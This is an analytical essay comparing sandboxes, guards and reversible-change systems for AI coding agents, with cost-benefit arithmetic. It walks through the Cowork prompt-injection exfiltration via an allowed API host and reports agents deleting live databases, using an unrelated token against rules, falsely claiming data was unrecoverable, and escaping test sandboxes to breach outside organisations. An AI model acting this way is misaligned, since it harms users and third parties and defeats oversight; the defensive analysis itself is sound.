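Cowork sent files to an attacker even though every limit worked as its designers intended. It allowed code to contact only approved addresses, which included `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without Anthropic's own service. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security company PromptArmor had found a way to steal files through that address.

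The attack started with a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the list of allowed destinations. The attacker could then collect the files from their account.

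Anthropic's engineers now suggest treating each entry on the list of approved addresses as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function available at that address. Anthropic had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It had approved one address so that Cowork could use the model, but that address also accepted uploads to anyone's Anthropic account. Apache Magpie makes a similar grant when it lets sandboxed commands contact GitHub.

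Anthropic fixed the leak by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine to check requests to its service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't do this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program.

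The fix depends on knowing which account a legitimate request should use. An administrator who allows a file-storage service would need an equivalent rule for that service. Claude Code's default proxy can't apply such a rule to encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise a forbidden destination as an allowed one.

Anthropic says that its model-based defences could not have helped because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. That is convincing for the phishing exercise, where the employee entered the attacker's instructions, but less convincing here, because the user had not asked for an upload. A classifier that compared the agent's actions with the user's request could have detected that mismatch, though it might have missed it because uploads to Anthropic's own service look routine.

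### Would a sandbox have prevented these incidents?

The Cowork attack required an outsider, but agents also misuse granted access by mistake, as in the three incidents from Anthropic's internal log: the deleted remote branches, the uploaded GitHub token and the attempted migration of a live database. Anthropic doesn't say what access each task required, so whether a sandbox would have stopped these incidents depends on how someone would have set it up.

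A sandbox on the engineer's computer probably wouldn't have saved the branches. An agent that publishes code has to reach the server with a working credential, and the same credential often permits deletion. A proxy like the one in Claude Code's cloud sessions, which lets the agent change only one agreed branch, would have been more useful.

The token is the strongest example in favor of isolation. If the agent had held a placeholder instead of the real token, it could still have used GitHub but would have had nothing of value to upload.

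Claude Code's command sandbox would probably have blocked the migration, though partly by accident. Most database programs don't use the sandbox's proxy, so according to Anthropic they can't connect from inside the sandbox even when the user has allowed the host. But a developer whose task involves the database will want the command to work, and Anthropic suggests running it outside the sandbox, where it has no file or network limits. Anthropic's example adds a rule that asks for approval each time, so a guard, rather than the sandbox, then protects the database.

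#### Replit, July 2025

SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that it lost a live database to the coding agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. SaaStr had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent then claimed that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025).

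A container on Lemkin's laptop would have made no difference, because neither the agent nor the database was there. The app used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised, so the agent could destroy customer records while working on what looked like a test version.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of the two databases. This is also a form of isolation, applied to the data instead of the machine, and it would have prevented this loss if the agent had no access to the live copy. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. Publishing still applies changes to tables and columns from the development version, so a mistaken change to the structure could reach the live database, though the user has a chance to notice it first.

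#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS had a separate staging environment, a test version of its live system. Its founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* before Railway had recovered the database. According to that account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would allow the deletion, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

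PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete live data. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, said narrower tokens existed but admitted that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the token worked on both staging and production, so separating them didn't restrict the agent.

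Whether a sandbox would have helped depends on where the file with the token was, which neither account specifies. If it was outside the project folder, a container with only that folder would have hidden it, but Claude Code's command sandbox, with its default read access, would not have. If it was inside, any sandbox that mounted the whole project would have exposed it. A network limit probably wouldn't have stopped the request, since an agent working on a system that Railway hosts may well need to contact Railway.

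A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion wherever the file was. Written instructions did not prevent it, although Crane says that the project's rules and Cursor's own both told the agent not to take such actions. Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession" that it had broken these rules, but the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. The confession does confirm that the rules were in the agent's context.

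### Tools that run outside

A sandbox may cover less of what an agent does than the user assumes. Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't cover the agent's file tools, hooks, local MCP servers or web tools. According to Anthropic, the sandbox's list of allowed hosts therefore doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages.

Administrators can restrict which folders an agent may use, but Anthropic says this restriction doesn't confine shell commands on Windows or on machines without the sandbox's supporting software.

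Cowork's virtual machine also doesn't contain everything Claude does. In the desktop version, file reads and writes, web fetches and local MCP servers run on the host. The application controls these with a permission system, and that guardrail protects the user's files from Claude's file tools. This may be adequate, but a flaw in the permission system would matter even if nobody could break out of the virtual machine. Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and the apps on the screen.

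Exceptions create further gaps, some wider than intended. Docker's commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer who needs `docker compose` has to exempt it. The command starts containers according to a project file, which the agent can edit before running the command outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The harness still checks permission for the command, but doesn't prompt the user if a rule already allows it.

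Running the whole Claude Code process in one container isolates its local tools but not a remote MCP server, which runs on someone else's computer. Once the user allows the connection, the container can't control what that server does with a request. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remote tool can change it after the user approves it.

Claude Code also used to let some code in a project take effect before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic received reports of three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review someone's changes, and the project included a settings file that defined a hook. Claude Code read the settings as it started, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder, so the attacker's hook ran immediately.

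Anthropic fixed these flaws by waiting for the user's consent before reading or running a project's configuration. Rashidi checked two such flaws against the US National Vulnerability Database. One let untrusted code run in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111. The other could leak data, including the user's Anthropic keys, until version 2.0.65. The command sandbox would not have contained the hook, because hooks run outside it. A container around the whole process would have limited the damage to the container's contents, which might still have included a key.

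### Boundaries that fail

A sandbox that covers every tool can still have holes. Some are flaws in widely used software. Rashidi describes "Leaky Vessels", a flaw in runc, the program that many systems use to start containers. It let a specially made container reach the host's files until the developers patched it. Other holes come from settings that undo the protection. For example, a sandboxed command that can use the host's Docker socket, the connection through which programs control Docker, effectively has access to the whole host.

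Capable models can find such weaknesses. Rashidi cites SandboxEscapeBench, which tests models on containers with deliberately planted faults of known kinds, including wrong settings, excessive privileges and kernel flaws. Leading models found and exploited them. The test doesn't show how often a model would escape from a patched container with sensible settings.

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed that the danger extends beyond benchmarks. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were in a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations from misconfigured test environments, according to Anadolu Agency's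 *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents are strong evidence that a weak sandbox may not contain a highly capable model, and that even a leading AI company can wrongly believe an environment is isolated. They also affected organisations that had no part in the tests. In hacking evaluations, a mistake in the network settings is as serious as a flaw in the sandbox software.

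The disclosures are much weaker evidence about an ordinary developer's container. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to find and exploit weaknesses, while an agent repairing a project's tests usually has no reason to. The Anthropic breaches also began with misconfigured environments, so they don't show that a properly configured container would have failed. The disclosures also don't give an escape rate that a developer could apply to routine work.

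Some of the risk carries over to routine work. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox just to finish a task, and a prompt injection could give a coding agent a hostile goal. A developer's container may also have broad internet access and no monitoring. It is probably sensible to check the container's settings before adopting stronger isolation.

Defenders of isolation can cite Anthropic's experience with its own products. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the virtual machine software, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that limits which system calls a program can make) had all been dependable, and that the faults were in the parts it had built around them, such as Cowork's proxy. Its engineers recommend established components because attackers have tested them for far longer than anything a company builds itself.

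According to Rashidi, contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules required attacks to work through ordinary use and excluded modes that skip permissions. The contest tested the agent products, which are much newer than the operating-system features beneath them.

This argument defends the components well but sandboxes only partly. Leaky Vessels was a flaw in a standard component, so long use doesn't guarantee safety. Anthropic's account also covers only one company's products and came out before the company disclosed the three breaches. More importantly, a useful sandbox needs custom parts. Someone has to choose the folders, supply the credentials and decide which hosts to allow, and a reliable virtual machine can't correct a bad choice.

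Those choices are at least easier to inspect than a model's judgement. The Cambridge team keeps each project's list of extra hosts in a file beside the code, so a colleague sees any addition during review. To check that Claude Code's sandbox is on, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to create a file in the home folder. The sandbox should block this unless the user has opened that folder to it. The request has to go through the agent because commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox.

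## What isolation costs

Setting up a sandbox takes work, because someone has to choose which folders, credentials and hosts it can access. The sandbox also takes time to start, and some tasks fail inside it because a file, device or service is missing. The user has to move the results out of the sandbox and check them, and a company's security staff may be unable to see what the agent is doing. People who find this tiresome may switch the sandbox off and lose its protection.

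### Rebuilding the working machine

A developer's laptop usually has years of installed tools, shell settings and saved logins, and a new container or virtual machine has almost none of them. Anthropic's sandbox runtime uses the laptop's own tools, but it still needs some configuration before it can run the whole Claude Code process. According to Anthropic, the user has to allow writes to the project, to the two places where Claude Code keeps its settings and to a temporary folder. The user also has to allow network access to the host that serves the model and, unless they use an API key, to two more hosts for signing in. If the runtime's settings file is missing, the runtime still starts but blocks all network access, so the user may first notice the mistake when a login fails.

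A sandbox still takes work after set-up. When one blocks a host the agent tries to reach, engineers at the University of Cambridge look up the refusal in a log, decide whether the project needs the host, and allow it if so. A project that keeps adopting new online services will keep needing this work.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people, mostly engineers, from a professional network, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried. Among the 33 who had used a sandbox, 8 had trouble with ports and other networking, 8 found it hard to set everything up from scratch, and 7 found file sharing with the host hard or slow. But 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. More of the 35 who had never used a sandbox had simply not considered one (21) than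 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort (9). The survey was informal, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandboxes are probably less common among developers in general.

Prasakis then built a sandbox, SideKernel, to address these complaints and compared it with four others on 23 features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12 each. The ranking is weak evidence, since Prasakis chose the features and built one of the sandboxes. The design is more informative because it shows how convenience can weaken isolation. SideKernel automatically makes any port the agent opens available on the laptop. This saves the developer a step, but a hostile agent could use it to expose a service of its own. SideKernel also connects the current folder without asking, so the agent can destroy anything in it.

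### Start-up time and running overhead

A virtual machine has to start a whole operating system. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports a boot time of about 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine, and its other comparisons imply about 0.03 seconds for a container.

Installing an environment's software can take longer than starting the environment. In a test in *Readie* (2026), a container that needed three software packages was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15.0 seconds of that, while starting the container and loading them took 2.1. Environments for real projects can be much larger. The container images used in *AgentCgroup* (2026) were between 2.9 and 17.3 gigabytes each, and the paper's start-up times exclude downloading them. Preparing an image in advance helps, but an agent often requests more packages partway through a task, because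 it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last.

The delay matters most when the sandbox starts often. If a virtual machine takes 6.5 seconds to boot and then runs for an hour, the boot adds about 0.2 per cent to the session. If every command gets a new machine, 200 commands add almost 22 minutes. *Sandlock* (2026) similarly argues that setting up a container can be out of proportion to a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. It proposes confining ordinary Linux processes instead, with a design goal of starting in under 10 milliseconds. Claude Code's command sandbox is similarly lightweight. Anthropic describes it as low-latency but gives no timings.

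Isolation can also slow work that is already under way. *IsolateGPT* (2024) describes an early system that kept an assistant's third-party apps apart and made them communicate through controlled channels. It reports an overhead of 30 per cent for about three-quarters of the test queries. Rashidi gives this figure as under 30 per cent. The overhead grew with the number of apps a query needed. The prototype was not optimised for speed, so a finished product might have less overhead. But the tests granted every permission automatically, so the results leave out the time a person would spend answering permission requests. The figure is also a poor guide to coding agents, which mostly run shell commands.

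### Work that fails at the boundary

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, drawn from 13 harnesses. In 41 of these, they judged that the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or GPU access, while others let the agent delete project files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often a sandbox interrupts ordinary work.

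Agents often have good reason to access files outside the project folder. Programs read settings from the user's home folder, and package managers write to shared folders. Zhong and colleagues gave several agents 112 small file tasks, some involving files outside the project. Codex completed them all but averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with about 1 for Claude Code. Codex tried each command in its sandbox first, and if the command was blocked, Codex had to ask the user and run it again outside. Some of the tasks with blocked commands would have failed in a stricter sandbox that never let commands run outside it.

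Running an agent in a virtual machine complicates web development. A developer usually checks a web page through a port on the same computer, but a program in a virtual machine opens its ports inside that machine. Three of the five sandboxes Prasakis compared can forward a port to the host only if the user names the port before starting the sandbox.

A mounted folder is the easiest way to get results out of a sandbox, because changes appear on the host immediately. But mounted folders don't behave quite like local ones. In all five sandboxes, programs inside weren't notified when a file changed on the host, so a test server that reloads after each edit might miss the developer's own edits. In two of them, read, write and execute permissions didn't carry across.

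Copying files into a sandbox protects the originals but takes more steps. To copy a file into Docker Sandboxes by hand, for instance, the user opens another terminal and types the file's path, the sandbox's name and a destination. A careful developer would review an agent's code wherever it ran, so the extra work of isolation is transferring files and checking for others that the agent may have left behind.

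### Cowork moves its agent out

Drawbacks like these led Anthropic to change the design of Claude Cowork. In the first version, the harness ran inside the virtual machine with everything else. Anthropic saw a security advantage in this because no process outside the virtual machine decided whether each command had to run inside it. Claude Code has such a process outside its sandbox, and a planted instruction or a tired user can lead it to make an exception.

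In exchange, Cowork gave up the assurance that nothing outside the virtual machine could act for the agent. In Claude Code, a planted instruction or a tired user can lead a process outside the sandbox to run a command unsandboxed. Cowork's first version had no such process. Anthropic's view that the change reduced security only slightly seems fair for shell commands, which still run inside the virtual machine, but less so for Claude's file tools, which now depend on a permission system on the host.

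Local MCP servers also moved out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine could break software they relied on. Some could not run inside at all because they had to work with a program on the host, such as a local database. Moving the servers out made these connections possible but removed the virtual machine's limits on what a faulty or malicious server could do to the user's computer. Administrators still choose which servers to allow.

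### What monitoring software can't see

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which appears to software on the host as a single process. EDR can detect that the process is running but can't inspect the commands inside. If an agent read every file in the workspace and packed them into an archive, EDR might raise an alarm if the commands ran directly on the laptop, but it would miss them in the virtual machine.

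Anthropic partly addresses this by letting administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's events afterwards. This keeps the isolation intact and gives investigators a record, but Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't replace live monitoring. An agent can delete a database or send out a key in seconds, long before anyone reads a log. Anthropic also notes that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request, so it may not look suspicious.

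The redesign presumably made the agent loop and local MCP servers visible to EDR again, since they now run on the host, but the agent's commands are still hidden. A sandbox can also provide information that a laptop normally doesn't. Of the five in Prasakis's comparison, only Docker Sandboxes keeps a live list of the hosts each sandbox has contacted. A security team could spot a strange destination on the list, but the list would not show which files the agent had read.

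### Making changes reversible

Some of these drawbacks shrink if the agent works on the real files, or close to them, and the user can undo its changes. In the reports with known outcomes that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40 per cent of the harm was at least partly irreversible and another 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair.

A Git worktree is the simplest arrangement, since the developer can review the agent's branch before merging it. Creating one takes about a second at most, but the new folder holds only the files that Git tracks, so the developer may have to add a `.env` file and install the project's packages again. A worktree also doesn't confine the agent, which can still reach the rest of the laptop. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git can undo only some of the damage an agent does. It doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore.

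#### Staging changes until the user agrees

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS, an addition to the Linux kernel, to cover every file an agent can reach. Suppose an agent builds a project containing a malicious package that tries to read the user's SSH key and add a line to the shell's startup file.

1. YoloFS pauses the attempt to read the key and asks the user about that specific file.
2. It stores the altered start-up file separately. The agent sees the new version, but the real file doesn't change.
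3. After the command, it takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the changes. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

The list in the third step shows the agent effects that a command's name may not reveal. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 ordinary-looking commands with destructive side effects, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code asked the user about one command and let the other ten cause damage. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it accepted the changes, including a deployment script's deletion of the source folder.

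Those three sets of changes were still waiting for the user's approval, so the real files were safe unless the user missed the problem in the final review. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, where a missing folder is hard to overlook. A user reviewing thousands of changed files after a long session could easily approve the same loss.

YoloFS added little overhead. It read and wrote large files at within about 2 per cent of the speed of an ordinary Linux file system. In a longer test that involved building the Linux kernel, committing more than 100,000 files added only 3.5 seconds. On the 112 small tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of user interactions from 0.9 with Claude Code alone to 0.4. Its main practical limit is that it works only on Linux.

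#### Fast snapshots

Staging covers files, but an agent's work may also depend on running programs. If Git restores yesterday's files while a test server keeps today's data in memory, the two no longer match. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox that saves and restores files and memory together, and compares it with other methods.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Restores running programs? |
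| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git worktree | 0.1 to 1 second | 0.1 to 1 second | No |
| E2B, a virtual-machine sandbox | 1.07 seconds | 0.42 seconds | Yes |
| CubeSandbox, a virtual-machine sandbox | 0.84 seconds | 0.64 seconds | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 milliseconds | 1.86 milliseconds | Yes |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the team's tests, an average step altered about 0.005 per cent of the stored files and 12 per cent of the memory. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts a new one on top, so it can go back by switching layers. For running programs, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and starts a new process from that copy. Restoring takes single-digit milliseconds. Saving takes a little longer, though Rashidi reports single-digit milliseconds for both. The agent doesn't have to wait for the save, because it happens while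 the model is generating its next action.

Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for systems that try many steps and backtrack often, and for training runs that need many copies of one environment. In those workloads, the virtual-machine sandboxes spent over 40 per cent of their time saving and restoring state. A developer who undoes two mistakes a day would hardly notice whether each undo took 2 milliseconds or half a second.

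#### Transactions

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, treats single commands like database transactions, which either take effect completely or leave the data as it was. The system copies the workspace before a command that might change it, then restores the copy if the command fails or deletes it if the command succeeds. With a 250-megabyte workspace, installing a Python package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5 per cent, but the increase between those two times is about 39 per cent.

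The more serious problem is how the system defines failure. A command that deletes the wrong folder normally finishes without an error, so the system would discard the copy that could have restored the folder. The method suits an installation that breaks halfway, but many of the worst accidents involve commands that run exactly as written.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole task as one transaction. It keeps local changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox, then checks them together before releasing anything. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but Cordon tracks the link from the logs to the message and can stop the secret from leaving, even if the summary has reworded it.

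Cordon stopped the harmful effects in all 45 risky test tasks, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped them in 14. Chen and colleagues built both Cordon and the checks they compared it with, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Undoing local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. The outbox suits notifications that can wait until the end of the task, but is less suitable when the agent needs a reply to continue, such as when it must create a cloud server before configuring it.

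### What no snapshot can undo

Cordon can't take back a message after releasing it. Yan notes that restoring files doesn't "un-send" a web request, and suggests reversing such actions with new ones. If an agent has started a cloud server by mistake, the system could tell the provider to shut it down. That stops further charges but doesn't refund earlier ones, and an email that someone has read can't be reversed this way.

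A key leak can't be undone, so Zhong and colleagues let the agent change files provisionally but ask the user before it reads sensitive ones. Staging file changes can make deletions easy to undo, but protecting secrets still requires limits on what the agent can read or send out.

For remote systems, the means of recovery has to exist where the damage happens. Restoring the PocketOS developer's computer from a perfect snapshot would not have recovered the company's deleted database.

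### When people turn limits off

Friction wastes time and can also lead users to bypass safeguards. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts disabled. Anthropic's data from June 2026 also show that almost half of active command-line users had written their own rules to let shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent had rules that give the agent nearly the same freedom, such as allowing any Python or JavaScript program.

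Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode. Some of the sessions presumably ran inside a container or virtual machine, so the figures don't show how many were unprotected.

Zhong and colleagues offer more direct evidence about sandboxes, though from individual reports. Some harnesses offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to disable the sandbox. In a related case, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Guards that block harmless actions can also lead users to turn them off.

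A looser limit that people keep on can therefore prevent more harm than a strict one they switch off. Roughly,

harm prevented = share of sessions with the limit on × share of harm it prevents when on.

Suppose a strict sandbox prevents 95 per cent of harm in the sessions where it runs, but it runs in only half of them. It then prevents 47.5 per cent of harm overall. A looser sandbox that prevents 80 per cent and runs in 95 per cent of sessions prevents 76 per cent overall. These invented figures assume all sessions are equally risky. In practice, people may switch the sandbox off for the tasks that need the widest access, and the strict sandbox would then do even worse.

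According to Anthropic, administrators can use centrally managed settings to make Claude Code's command sandbox compulsory for employees. Claude Code can't enforce the use of a container in the same way, so the company needs device-management software to stop people from running the agent outside one. Even with a compulsory sandbox, someone still has to allow access to the host or folder that a blocked test needs.

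## Which work suits which approach

A sandbox is worth using when the extra harm it prevents, compared with a guard, outweighs the extra trouble it causes. Both amounts depend on the task, and simple algebra shows which facts about the task matter most.

### A break-even rule

Take one kind of task that an agent does repeatedly, and let

- h be the average number of dangerous actions the agent attempts per task
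- L be the loss if one of them succeeds on the working machine
- m be the guard's miss rate
- r be the share of that loss that is still possible from inside the sandbox
- B be the guard's cost per task, including prompts and false blocks
- C be the sandbox's cost per task, including a share of the set-up.

With no protection, the expected loss per task is hL. A guard lets through a share m of the dangerous actions, so using a guard alone costs hmL + B. A sandbox alone costs hrL + C. The sandbox is therefore cheaper when

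h(m − r)L > C − B.

The left side is the extra loss that the sandbox prevents, and the right side is its extra cost.

Suppose the agent attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks and 5 per cent of the loss is still possible inside the sandbox. These figures and the losses in the table are invented. The miss rates are the 17 per cent that Anthropic reported for auto mode and the 81 per cent that Ji and colleagues measured on vague requests.

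| Loss (L) | Miss rate (m) | Expected loss with a guard | Expected loss with a sandbox | Extra cost the sandbox can justify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 17% | $3.40 | $1.00 | $2.40 |
| $20,000 | 81% | $16.20 | $1.00 | $15.20 |
| $400 | 17% | 7 cents | 2 cents | 5 cents |

If a developer's time costs $1 a minute, the sandbox can take up about two and a half minutes of it per task in the first row, 15 minutes in the second and three seconds in the third before it costs more than it saves. Whether set-up is worthwhile depends on how often the developer reuses the sandbox. Two hours of set-up costs $120, which the sandbox recovers after 50 tasks in the first row, 8 in the second and 2,500 in the third, if it takes up no more of the developer's time.

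With the first row's figures, using both methods leaves an expected loss of hmrL, or $0.17 a task, compared with $1.00 for the sandbox alone and $3.40 for the guard alone. This assumes that the two fail independently. If the guard missed everything that the sandbox let through, the expected loss would stay at $1.00.

Many users already have a guard, because recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode. The practical question is then whether to add a sandbox, which is worthwhile if

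hm(1 − r)L > C.

With the first row's figures, a sandbox is worth adding if it costs less than $3.23 a task. For someone who already has the sandbox, the guard is worth adding if it costs less than 83 cents.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats h and m as fixed, but an attacker can change both. A valuable target attracts more attempts, and if an attacker can keep rewriting a blocked attack until one version gets past the guard, m is effectively 1. A sandbox with r at 5 per cent then prevents $19.00 of expected loss per task instead of $2.40. But r isn't fixed either, since the attacker who stole files from Claude Cowork used the one address that the product had to allow. It is safer to assume that an attacker will find the worst use of every permitted host and credential.

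The rule also relies on average losses, which can mislead people who couldn't absorb a single large one. Losing $2 million once in 100,000 tasks has the same expected cost as losing $20,000 once in 1,000, but the larger loss could close a small company. Even the smaller loss may come sooner than a team would expect from the average. A team that runs 5,000 tasks a year behind the guard in the first row has a 57 per cent chance of losing $20,000 at least once that year.

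The value of r can hide the same problem. An r of 5 per cent might mean that every accident costs $1,000, or that one accident in 20 still costs the full $20,000. Giving the agent a copy of the files tends to produce the first pattern. A sandbox that hides most credentials but includes the login for a live database tends to produce the second. Anyone worried about the worst case should assume that such a sandbox offers little protection.

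The hardest input to estimate is h. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports 288 runs of Claude Code on tasks with planted attacks. The agent never proposed an unauthorised action, so the experiment couldn't measure how much its guard helped. Zero cases in 288 independent runs would still be consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 100, which is ten times the figure used above.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found far higher rates. The study tested Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands on 500 scenarios with harmless requests. The agents overstepped in 0.2 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the harness and the model. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish and a file called `.env.old`, which held the only copy of some live credentials. Three of the four agents deleted that file. But the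 study kept only scenarios in which a scripted reckless agent broke more limits than a scripted cautious one, so the set probably contains many more chances to overstep than ordinary work does.

Someone who can't estimate h can still calculate how large it would have to be:

h > (C − B) / ((m − r)L).

A sandbox may cost $1 more per task than a guard that misses 17 per cent of dangerous attempts. At that price, the sandbox is worth using if dangerous attempts occur in more than 1 in 2,400 tasks with $20,000 at stake, or more than 1 in 48 tasks with $400 at stake. A developer may be able to judge whether their work is above such a threshold without knowing the exact rate.

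### Unattended runs

The guard's miss rate usually determines whether agents that work overnight or in the background need a sandbox. Nobody is there to interrupt them, so they may build on a mistake for hours.

Guards also cause more trouble in unattended work, because a false block can spoil the whole job. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs started from a script with `claude -p` now use Manual mode by default, and the harness denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for that approval in advance. A sandbox takes less effort per run in these jobs, since the developer can reuse the same container every night. Isolating the whole harness is therefore usually the better choice.

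Anthropic reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. That review can keep bad code out of the product, but it comes too late to prevent a leaked key or a deleted dataset, so it isn't a reason to run the agents without a container.

### Unfamiliar repositories and web pages

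The miss rate is also the deciding factor when an agent handles material from strangers, because the danger may not appear in the command. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to remove old build files and rebuild a program. What `make clean` deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile, so a guard that reads only the command can't tell whether it will remove just the `build` folder or the source code and Git history.

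The researchers built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They tested six existing protection systems, and the agent caused the harm in 35.3 to 94.1 per cent of the tasks, depending on the system. They designed the tasks to defeat checks on a command's text, so the rates would be lower in a typical project and are more relevant to a repository whose author may be hostile.

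The other terms also favour isolation, which makes examining a stranger's repository the clearest case for a container or virtual machine. The repository contains nothing the user would miss, and the agent rarely needs the user's keys to examine it, so r can be close to zero. C is low because the user has few files or settings to bring into the sandbox.

Browsing is harder to isolate because the agent may need to contact thousands of websites. Egress control can't do much if almost every destination is permitted, so keeping private files and logins out of the environment matters more. Anthropic similarly suggests trying remote tools from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first.

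### Batch and test jobs

For work such as running tests or converting thousands of files, the choice depends on the cost of the sandbox, which is usually low. Many teams already use continuous integration (CI), in which a server tests each code change, often on a fresh machine, so the sandbox adds almost no cost. The main danger is that the CI server holds a credential for publishing software, which would raise r sharply. Withholding that credential from the test job solves this, and a separate job can publish the software.

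These jobs also suit Caper, a combined method that *Shall We Approve?* introduces. Caper takes a snapshot of the container before each command, then runs the command with the network off. It records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A second model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something safer.

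On 682 tasks from a benchmark called SABER, agents caused harm in 6.7 per cent of runs with Caper and at least 14.8 per cent with each of the six other systems. On the tasks with hidden deletions and overwrites, agents caused harm in 7.8 per cent of runs with Caper, which blocked only 1 per cent of the harmless versions. The researchers designed both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, and each system attempted each task only once. The advantage is still plausible because the second model can detect that the source code has disappeared.

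Caper can undo changes only inside the container, which is why it turns the network off. It could allow downloads from a package registry, since restoring the snapshot removes the downloaded files, but it couldn't undo a sent email or a change to a remote database.

### Supervised coding on one's own project

When a developer works with an agent on their own code, the choice depends mainly on r, the share of the risk that remains with a sandbox, which differs between the things at risk. A sandbox around the real workspace leaves r close to 1 for uncommitted code, because the agent can still delete it. For keys elsewhere on the laptop, r can be close to zero.

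Suppose the agent endangers $400 of uncommitted code once in 1,000 tasks, and a key whose theft would cost $20,000 once in 10,000 tasks. The guard misses 17 per cent of both. The sandbox does nothing for the code and leaves 5 per cent of the loss from the key. With these invented figures, the expected losses per task are:

| Protection | Code | Key | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard | 6.8 cents | 34 cents | 40.8 cents |
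| Sandbox | 40 cents | 10 cents | 50 cents |
| Both, if they fail independently | 6.8 cents | 1.7 cents | 8.5 cents |

The guard and the sandbox are about equally good overall, but they protect different things. Adding the sandbox to the guard saves about 32 cents a task, so a developer who gives the agent 50 tasks a week would save about $16, or 16 minutes of their time. That saving easily justifies a command sandbox that takes a few minutes to turn on, but not a container that causes half an hour of trouble a week. Pushing commits to another server often reduces L for the code without either tool.

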